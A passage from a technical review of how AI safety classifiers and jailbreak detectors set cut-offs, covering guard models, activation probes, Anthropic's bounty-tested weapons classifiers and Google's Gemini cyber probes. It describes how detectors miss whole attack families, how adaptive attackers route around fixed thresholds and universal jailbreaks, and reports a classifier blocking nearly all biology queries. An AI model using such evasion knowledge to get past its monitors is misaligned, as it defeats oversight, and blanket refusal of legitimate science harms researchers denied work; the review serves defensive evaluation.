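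The same caution applies to WildGuard's results on a version of HarmBench with jailbreak prompts, where it had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that an accurate guard can still be unreliable. If all of these prompts count as harmful, as the ordinary HarmBench prompts do, an F1 of 92.8% means WildGuard caught about 87% of them. Overconfidence about the 13% it missed can add at most 13 points to the ECE. The rest has to come from correct "unsafe" verdicts with too little confidence. Such underconfidence is a problem for an operator who blocks only at high scores, but it is the opposite of the overconfidence WildGuard showed on mixed data.

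### Borrowed calibration sets

Another correction, temperature scaling, does need labels. It divides the guard's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 pulls confidence toward 50% without changing any verdict. Most of the twelve datasets had no spare examples for calibration, so Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest and used it for the other datasets. For WildGuardMix, they also tried fitting it on 100 examples from that dataset's training data. The table gives the ECE on WildGuardMix for three versions of Llama-Guard.

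| Guard and task | Uncorrected | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama-Guard 2, prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama-Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama-Guard, replies | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama-Guard 2, replies | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama-Guard 3, replies | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

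A hundred examples from the right source worked better than the 450 in XSTest. For replies, using a temperature fitted on another dataset made two of the three guards worse than they were with no correction.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports much larger gains from the same method. A single temperature per model cut the ECE of six general-purpose language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Hu fitted each temperature on one half of a pool of examples and tested it on the other, so the calibration data matched the test data by design. An operator can expect gains of that size only with labelled examples from its own traffic.

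### Balanced tests and newer guards

Hu's benchmark avoids one-sided datasets and takes about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks. Roughly half of the items are harmful, and every model is tested on the same ones. Most of the models tested are older open models. The general-purpose models averaged 94% confidence but were right 74% of the time.

The benchmark contains both harmful and harmless items, and results from only one half can be misleading. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3.0% on the harmful half and 73.0% on the harmless half, where it flagged 85% of the items. A benchmark with only harmful items would have made it look very well calibrated. A low ECE on both halves together doesn't guarantee a good moderator either. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

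The four dedicated guards were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model. Hu found average expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 7.6% for NVIDIA's Aegis to 17.8% for Google's ShieldGemma, although Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage because their training data overlapped with some of the test data. ShieldGemma also missed 50.2% of the harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and the benchmarks cover many more. Hu reported rates of false alarms (9.7%) and misses (19.4%) for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, but couldn't calculate an ECE from the model's own probabilities because OpenAI's interface doesn't provide them.

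The even split between harmful and harmless items raises the same prevalence problem as Perspective. Hu calculates which model would have the lowest weighted error at different rates of harm. If a miss counts as much as a false alarm and 5% of content is harmful, that model is OLMo, which misses more than half of the harmful content. All items are in English, so the benchmark can't show whether a cut-off works in other languages.

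*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) gives expected calibration errors (ECEs) for more recent guards on seven datasets. Lek, Mălan and colleagues did not match these datasets to any service, and they do not report that the benchmarks' creators did. The spread of ECEs is narrower than in 2024 but still wide.

| Guard | Tested by | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | Liu and colleagues | 9.0% (OpenAI moderation) | 68.1% (HarmBench) |
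| WildGuard | Liu and colleagues | 4.4% (SimpleSafetyTests) | 33.8% (OpenAI moderation) |
| Llama Guard 4 | Lek and colleagues | 3.4% (XSTest replies) | 27.1% (BeaverTails) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Lek and colleagues | 3.2% (XSTest replies) | 26.9% (OpenAI moderation) |
| LLaDA-Guard | Lek and colleagues | 1.9% (XSTest replies) | 16.0% (OpenAI moderation) |

LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model, had the best average, 8.75%. It estimates how likely a text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, then takes the ratio. To turn that ratio into a probability, Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, an assumption Jigsaw also built into Perspective.

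### Leaving one dataset out

ECE describes the quality of a detector's scores, but a more basic worry is whether the detector has learned to recognise attacks at all. Developers often pool several datasets, shuffle the prompts and hold back a random part for testing. Many detectors have an AUROC above 0.99 on such tests.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, checked this practice on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some contain harmful requests or jailbreaks, and others contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, documents or tool results that an AI agent processes. The harmless sources include Dolly and emails from the energy company Enron. The detector was a probe, a small classifier that classifies the internal activations of the model it monitors.

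The alternative to a random split is leave-one-dataset-out testing:

1. Remove one dataset completely.
2. Train the probe on all the others.
3. Score the prompts in the removed dataset.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, then compute the AUROC over all the scores.

Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17 rounds. The AUROC fell for every model that the probe watched.

| Model | Random split | Leave one dataset out |
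|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A separate test set did not reveal the problem, because its prompts came from the same sources as the training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.997 on the official test splits of six of the datasets.

The averages combine very different results. For one collection of 10,000 prompts, half of them attacks, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test split and 69.1% when the probe was trained without any of that dataset. For another collection, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Results on the same dataset also differed between models. When a set of injections hidden in tool results was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of them and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

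Some of the fall in AUROC may be an artefact. A dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUROC of its own, so the figure compares scores pooled from 17 slightly different probes, one for each round. The drops in accuracy on single datasets don't have this problem, and several are larger.

### How a classifier can learn the dataset

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In one of the malicious sets, people try to extract a password from a chatbot, and every prompt opens with the same instructions about keeping that password secret. The Enron set contains only harmless emails. A classifier can label both sets correctly without recognising any attacks if it learns to associate the password instructions with malicious prompts and the look of an office email with harmless ones. A random split puts both patterns in the training and test data,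 so this shortcut still works in testing, but it fails when an attacker sends an email.

Fomin tested whether the activations contain enough information for this by training a second classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of more interpretable parts. Random guessing among 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

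Fomin then looked for individual features that act as shortcuts. If $w_j$ is the weight that the detector gives to feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature with a retention near 1 matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. A retention near zero means that the feature's weight depends on one dataset, and a negative retention means that its weight changes sign when that dataset is removed. When features with a retention below 0.5 were counted as shortcuts, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) qualified. The share depends a good deal on the cutoff, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

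This is good evidence that shortcuts exist, but weaker evidence that they explain the fall in AUROC. When Fomin deleted the 14 features, AUROC on new datasets barely moved, probably because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Single-class datasets don't fully explain it either, since accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a fuller mix of malicious and harmless prompts. Leaving out a dataset can also remove a style of attack from the training data, and a probe may fail on that dataset because it wasn't trained on anything similar. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions in the activations that identify them, improved accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

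### One cut-off, many datasets

Fomin also looked for the cut-off with the best F1 on each mixed dataset, again using probes that were not trained on that dataset. The best cut-off was 0.01 for two datasets and 0.73 for another. Over all the data, it was 0.01, which gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default of 0.5.

Part of this range comes from the mix of prompts in each dataset. In one of the two datasets with a best cut-off of 0.01, 95% of the prompts are malicious, so a low cut-off is bound to score well. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 0.98. The mix can't explain the low cut-off in the other dataset, where only 37% of the prompts are malicious and using the default cut-off of 0.5 lowers F1 by 8 points. At the top of the range, the exact cut-off matters little, because using 0.5 instead of 0.73 lowers F1 by less than one point.

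False positive rates are easier to interpret because they don't depend on the share of attacks. At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts, 2.0% of prompts from OpenOrca, another instruction dataset, and 17.4% of Enron emails. A developer who had tested the detector only on Dolly would greatly underestimate how often it would flag harmless messages in an email assistant.

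### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch directly in November 2026. They ran five detectors on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published jailbreaks. Four of the detectors use the internal signals of the model under attack, and the fifth, a simpler one, measures how unusual the text is.

For each combination, they set the cut-off to allow 5% false positives on 200 Dolly prompts, then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which people had typed into a public demo of Vicuna. The ranges below span the four chat models.

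| Detector | False-positive rate on ToxicChat | Flags per million harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Intended budget | 5% | 50,000 |
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 116,000–272,000 |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 78,000–304,000 |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 124,000–198,000 |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 26,000–98,000 |
| Text-only detector | 12.2–17.4% | 122,000–174,000 |

Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks for every million harmless prompts. Even if MTK caught every attack, fewer than one in a hundred of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

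These rates result from the source of the calibration prompts, not the small size of the Dolly set. Most are above the 9% or so that chance could produce, even after a correction for the number of comparisons, and MTK's false-positive rate was lower with cut-offs from equally small sets of ToxicChat prompts.

Another possible explanation is that some of the "harmless" prompts from real users were attempted jailbreaks. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that Anthropic has used to tune its jailbreak classifiers. The Dolly cut-offs exceeded the budget in 19 of 20 detector-model combinations, and removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Cut-offs from ToxicChat and WildChat each worked better on the other dataset than the Dolly cut-offs did, though neither transferred exactly.

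Dolly prompts get unusually low scores, so a cut-off set on them is too low for anything else. This may be partly because MTK compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts, and 300 of the harmless ones come from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues kept those 300 out of the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts still resemble them. Fomin's result suggests that this resemblance is only part of the explanation, since a probe built without any Dolly data also flagged almost no Dolly prompts.

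MTK's creators may not have chosen Dolly. They used harmless ToxicChat prompts in their main evaluation, and they describe calibrating on part of a validation set. But the code they released for language models omits the step that sets the cut-off, so Tehabsim and colleagues could not reproduce that step exactly, and neither can any other outsider who downloads the detector.

Other detectors have failed in similar ways. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents based on text similarity. Its threshold produced no alerts on 192 calibration items for either of two models. On new harmless tasks, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. The new tasks changed both the wording of the requests and the format of the source material, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

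*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case, a detector that tracks risk over a whole conversation. With a threshold of 0.018, set on the public benchmark CoSafe, it flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in a sample from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats. With a threshold of 0.643 or 0.994, set on two versions of a benchmark made for this kind of detector, it flagged none of about 1,000. But a second detector calibrated on that benchmark still flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of the same conversations, depending on the version.

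### What resetting the cut-off costs

Calibrating on prompts from real users can reduce false positives, but the detectors then catch fewer attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's cut-off on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. The new cut-off was higher, and on Llama-2 MTK caught only 18 of 42 prompts from one attack family, compared with 39 using the Dolly cut-off. The linear probe's average detection rate fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. Much of the protection these detectors had seemed to offer came from flagging far more harmless prompts than the false-positive budget allowed.

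The averages also conceal attack families that MTK misses almost completely. This table gives its results after the reset.

| Chat model | Flags per million harmless prompts | Average detection, 12 families | Families with under 20% detection | Detection of worst family | AUROC for worst family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 54,000 | 57.0% | 2 | 3.4% | 0.902 |
| Llama-3 | 32,000 | 74.2% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.918 |
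| Mistral | 48,000 | 60.8% | 2 | 10.8% | 0.925 |
| Vicuna | 42,000 | 55.4% | 2 | 2.6% | 0.850 |

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.918 and still catch only 0.2% of attacks. AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so if every prompt in an attack family scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92. A cut-off that flags 5% of harmless prompts then lies above all of the attacks and catches none, while one that flags 8% catches every one. AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, including many that no operator would use because they would flag a third or half of all harmless traffic.

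The problem extends beyond MTK. In 11 of the 16 combinations of four internal detectors and four chat models, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20%. In other cases the detector ranked the attacks badly, so no cut-off would have helped much. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a false-alarm limit of 1%, or 10,000 per million, because 50,000 per million is a lot for a busy service. At that limit, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although the best mean AUROC was 0.962.

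AUROC can also stay almost the same while a fixed cut-off stops working. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested probes on updated models without changing the cut-offs. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in the main comparisons.

### Adding examples of the missed attacks

If a detector misses a family of attacks, a developer might add examples of it to the reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling one of the missed families, and reset the cut-off each time. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Vicuna, it rose from 1.1% to 100%, while the average for the others fell from 56.3% to 49.2%. On Mistral, detection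 of the targeted family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same number of references with ordinary malicious prompts had much smaller effects in most cases, so the type of example was largely responsible.

MTK's published results also depend on a random seed, a number that determines which reference prompts the software draws. The released code fixes one seed for each chat model. Among 50 runs with different seeds, the run with the released seed had the second-highest average AUROC on Llama-2 and the highest on the other three models. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but they recommend reporting results over many draws, along with the false-positive rate on realistic traffic and the detection rate for each attack family.

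Their own figures also have limits. ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate the traffic of a particular service, and software rather than people labelled the WildChat prompts as harmless. The tests used adapted versions of GradSafe on three of the four chat models and of HiddenDetect on all four, so the results are not a ranking of the original detectors. The detection rate is the share of attack prompts flagged, including those that would not have led the chatbot to give a harmful answer. All the attacks were already public, and nobody adjusted them to get past these detectors.

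## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, tuned on WildChat and tested by recruited attackers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays people to try to get past its classifiers. The classifiers look for prompts and replies that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), training starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes prompts and replies for each topic, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these and on harmless text from contractors rather than from Claude's users.

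The main worry is a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. An amateur would need detailed answers to many questions to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous.

To choose a cut-off, Anthropic needs ordinary users to measure the false-positive rate and attackers to measure the detection rate. Ordinary traffic contains too few weapons requests to measure detection, and people paid to attack a classifier set it off far more often than ordinary users do, so Anthropic can't use them to estimate the false-positive rate.

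### Who wrote WildChat

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and took their ordinary users from WildChat. For the first two systems, they chose cut-offs that gave a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected WildChat through two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice that the researchers could collect and publish their conversations. The researchers published 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, collected between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024.

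About 53% of the exchanges are in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. The United States, Russia and China are the largest sources. Among the English conversations in a sample, 62% were creative writing or help with writing, and 7% were coding. Together, two moderation tools flagged 10.5% of the users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. Zhao and colleagues also counted about 9,800 uses of seven jailbreak prompts, many of them copied word for word from the internet.

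They suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site with registration. The hosting site probably brought in many IT workers, and links on Reddit brought in others. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the daily numbers of conversations and addresses towards the end of the period covered by a later release, which has 4.8 million conversations. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2024 paper but don't specify which release they used.

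WildChat is still a much better choice than a curated set such as Dolly. Real people wrote its prompts in many languages, and it is large enough to estimate a rate as low as 0.1%. It is also public, so Anthropic can compare classifiers on the same conversations without using its customers' chats.

### From WildChat to real traffic

Anthropic then measured how many real queries each system refused.

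| System | How the cut-off was set | Real queries refused | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.1% on WildChat | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% on WildChat | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | Second stage: 0.1% on WildChat by itself; first stage: on attack data | 0.036% | 360 |
| Production system | Not stated | 0.050% | 500 |

The last-generation system has one classifier for prompts and another for replies, while the exchange classifier judges each reply together with its prompt. Both were tuned to the same target refusal rate on WildChat, but on real queries the older system's rate was 27% below the target and the exchange classifier's was 62% below. The older system's rate was therefore almost twice the exchange classifier's, so no single correction converts a WildChat rate into a production rate. The difference may partly reflect traffic, since the older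 system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, and people may use the two models for different things.

Cunningham and colleagues don't explain why the rates came out below the target, but a plausible reason is that WildChat contains jailbreak attempts. If these attempts use up part of the 0.1% allowance, the cut-off has to be higher to stay within it, so ordinary traffic reaches it less often, and some of the 0.1% would be correct detections. The paper calls the same figure a "refusal rate" in some places and a "false positive rate" in others, but the second term is accurate only if WildChat contains almost nothing that the classifier should block.

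The texts also differ in length. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 inputs from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which averaged about 19,300 tokens (words or parts of words). A whole WildChat conversation averages about 1,900 tokens, going by the figures in its paper. Longer texts give a classifier more chances to flag something, so this would, if anything, raise the production rate. WildChat's users were also talking to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024, before the Claude models in these tests existed.

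The exchange classifier refused fewer real queries than planned, which is pleasant for users. But if Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of them, it could have lowered the classifier's cut-off and probably caught more attacks. Academic detectors calibrated on Dolly, by contrast, flagged far more real prompts than intended.

The cascade refuses a query only if both of its stages flag it. The first classifier screens every query and sends about 10% of traffic to a second, which uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose a cut-off for the first stage that flagged the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming, which means deliberate attacks to find weaknesses. They calibrated the second stage to a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat as if it worked alone. Adding the first stage could only lower that rate, so 0.1% was an upper limit for the whole cascade on WildChat.

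In the production system, a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The final score combines the two. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated experimental versions of this design to 0.1% on WildChat, but they don't say how they set the cut-offs for the production version. The production version's rate of 0.050% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without affecting what users see. The deployment ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, including the Christmas holidays, when presumably fewer scientists were at work.

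### The 2025 estimate of 0.38%

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported a year earlier. The older figure belongs to a classifier that screened only for chemical weapons and had looser limits. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of cut-offs for prompts and replies, and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting three conditions:

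- at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns,
- at most 5% false positives on WildChat prompts with a single turn,
- at most 5 percentage points of extra refusals on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals.

They then ran the system on 5,000 random conversations from Free and Pro users of Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its square root, so a rough 95% range is

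$$\frac{19 \pm 1.96\sqrt{19}}{5000} \approx 0.21\% \text{ to } 0.55\%$$

An exact calculation gives a range of 0.23% to 0.59%. Even the bottom of that range is more than four times the new system's 0.05%, so chance alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Part of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% might come from a change of unit, because the 2025 figure is a share of conversations and the 2026 figure is a share of queries. At 0.05% per query, a conversation with ten queries could have up to a 0.5% chance of at least one refusal, though the real chance is probably lower because refusals tend to cluster in the same conversations. The cut-offs also changed. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the last-generation design and set it to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, it refused only 0.073% of real queries. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from stricter cut-offs, retraining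 and the change of unit rather than from the newer architecture.

### Biologists and chemists

A low average refusal rate across all users can hide a high rate for the few who work on related subjects. For example, if 1% of queries were about chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refuses 5% of those queries.

Sharma and colleagues checked this for their chemical-weapons classifiers.

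| Population | Result |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations in the sample | 0.38 points of extra refusals |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4 points of extra refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark | 1.50% false positives |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark | 26.05% false positives |

The classifiers added refusals about nine times as often on WildChat's chemistry conversations as on general traffic. Claude had already refused 3.6% of the chemistry conversations before the classifiers were added. The classifiers blocked about one in four advanced questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, since larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. For the 2026 systems, Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless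 scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but give no figure.

Anthropic has since taken a much more restrictive approach with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that it released in June 2026. Its narrower weapons classifiers run on all its recent frontier models, and Fable 5 also has broader ones (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). When one of these fires, a less capable Claude model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. But the average was again a poor guide for scientists, because Anthropic initially chose to block almost all biology queries (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

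An update in August cut these fallbacks by about 85%. If people kept asking the same questions, roughly 15% of biology queries would still go to the weaker model, but biologists who kept being turned away may have switched to something else. The classifier still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic's help page advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development.

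These blocks don't necessarily count as false positives. Anthropic uses that term for requests outside the classifier's intended scope, and it deliberately includes "dual-use" research, which could be beneficial or harmful, in that scope. Blocking a virologist's request for a harmless dual-use project therefore counts as a correct detection. The classifier also has a safety margin, in which Anthropic knowingly blocks requests that are very likely benign.

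Anthropic acknowledged that a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users can report false positives only if they know that a classifier has intervened. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for how it had handled another safeguard, which covers the development of advanced AI models, and agreed to make it visible to users.

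### Bounty hunters as a sample of attackers

For the other population, Anthropic recruited attackers. Sharma and colleagues ran the first programme with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of them chosen with the help of a Claude model that graded applicants on effort, skill and ethics. About 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 per report for using a single jailbreak strategy to get detailed answers to ten weapons-related questions. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the task, based on usage logs, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

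That result comes from thousands of hours of human testing on a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate that would make it useless as a product. The recruits never attacked the later version with the tolerable 0.38% figure. Sharma and colleagues tested that version automatically, and it blocked about 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts.

Cunningham and colleagues report both kinds of figure for each of their four systems. They used eight target questions and paid up to $35,000 for the best attacks. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, as measured by an automatic marking scheme. Recruits spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, made about 198,000 attempts and found one such vulnerability.

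The last column of this table treats discoveries as independent chance events and gives a 95% range for the underlying rate.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
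| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The ranges overlap a great deal. If the production system were no better than the last generation, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The production system may well be more robust, but these counts are weak evidence for that.

The discovery rate also depends on who the recruits were and how Anthropic paid them. Anthropic gave recruits credits to spend on queries to the first two systems, while queries to the other two didn't use up credits. Not having to spend credits encourages people to send more queries, which can lower the discovery rate even if the classifier is no better. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave recruits practice questions with marking schemes, and moved money away from attacks that answered fewer questions.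 The choice of questions can matter a lot. In the 2025 programme, only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

Cunningham and colleagues counted as attack queries only those from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude anyone who had joined for the free access. The number of attack queries and the rate calculated from it both depend on that cutoff.

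Sharma and colleagues went a step further and used their recruits to estimate real-world protection. They imagined a process with 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. With an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the classifiers, they assumed that an attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the other 40%, in which case a step succeeds only 50% of the time. The 60% comes from their most successful recruit, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. The chance of success per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing the process falls by a factor of

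$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{50} \approx 36{,}000$$

In a simulation by Sharma and colleagues, the classifiers reduced the chance of completing the process by a median of about 100,000-fold. They call the model an illustration and think it overstates what attackers can do. But the result is extremely sensitive to the choice of attacker. Someone who got full detail for 90% of the steps would succeed at each step 90.5% of the time, and the classifiers would then reduce the chance of completing the process only about 11-fold.

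### Attackers who adapt

A larger and more skilled group of recruits would help, but arguably no fixed sample can represent attackers. A cut-off keeps its error rate only if later cases resemble the ones used to set it. This is roughly true for ordinary users, because a student's chemistry question doesn't depend on where Anthropic has put the cut-off. Attackers, however, choose their prompts according to what the classifier lets through. If it blocks one approach, they try another, so the attacks that matter most are missing from the sample. Adding last year's attacks to the sample fixes the gaps they exposed, but attackers can then change their approach again.

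After the 2025 programme, further testing of Anthropic's last-generation design uncovered two new classes of attack. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases. In a fixed collection of some 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, only about 1.4% of the attacks got a harmful answer past their best probe. That rate is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't predict how the probe would do against people trying to beat it.

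The reply is that recruits also see which attempts fail and change their approach, so sustained human testing is not a fixed sample. In 2025 they had some advantages over a real attacker, because Anthropic described the system's architecture to them and told them which of their answers had passed. Human testing also covers the whole system. One apparent universal jailbreak in 2025 came from a software error outside the classifier, which a test of the classifier on stored prompts would have missed.

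Testing with recruited attackers can also show how much effort an attack takes. Recruits found four jailbreaks that got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only one they found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Anthropic accepts that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims instead to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. An estimate of the hours needed is useful for that purpose even if the list of attacks is incomplete.

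The reply works best for attackers with roughly the same skills, tools and motivation as the recruits. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. A state weapons programme could supply both, and a universal jailbreak would be worth far more to it than $35,000.

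Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers have had similarly mixed results. Anthropic reported at launch that participants in an external bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

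## Google's cyber-misuse probes for Gemini

Anthropic tuned its classifiers on conversations that academics had collected, but Google DeepMind researchers could sample prompts from Google's own products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used such prompts to build and test probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public Gemini services.

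The probes in Google's experiments read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's input. If a probe's score is above the cut-off, Google can intervene before the model answers. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model would need to check the same prompt.

Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because defenders ask for many of the same things as attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the abilities that help people find and patch vulnerabilities can also help others exploit them. The paper's examples of attack prompts include "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", although a security student might ask that too. Its harmless examples include a request to explain how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach.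 Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short examples of both kinds.

### Nine kinds of data

Kramár and colleagues sorted their data by whether they used it for training, for validation (which includes choosing the cut-off) or only for the final test. The last column gives the weight of an error on each kind of data.

| Data | Training | Validation | Test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 |
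| Short harmless security prompts | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Long harmless inputs | No | No | Yes | 50 |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Long inputs containing an attack | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks added | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes | 5 |

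The validation data includes only two of the nine kinds. Its short harmless prompts include real users' messages, with personal information removed, and come from a different Google product than the training prompts. None of them are about coding, while all the short harmless prompts in the test are.

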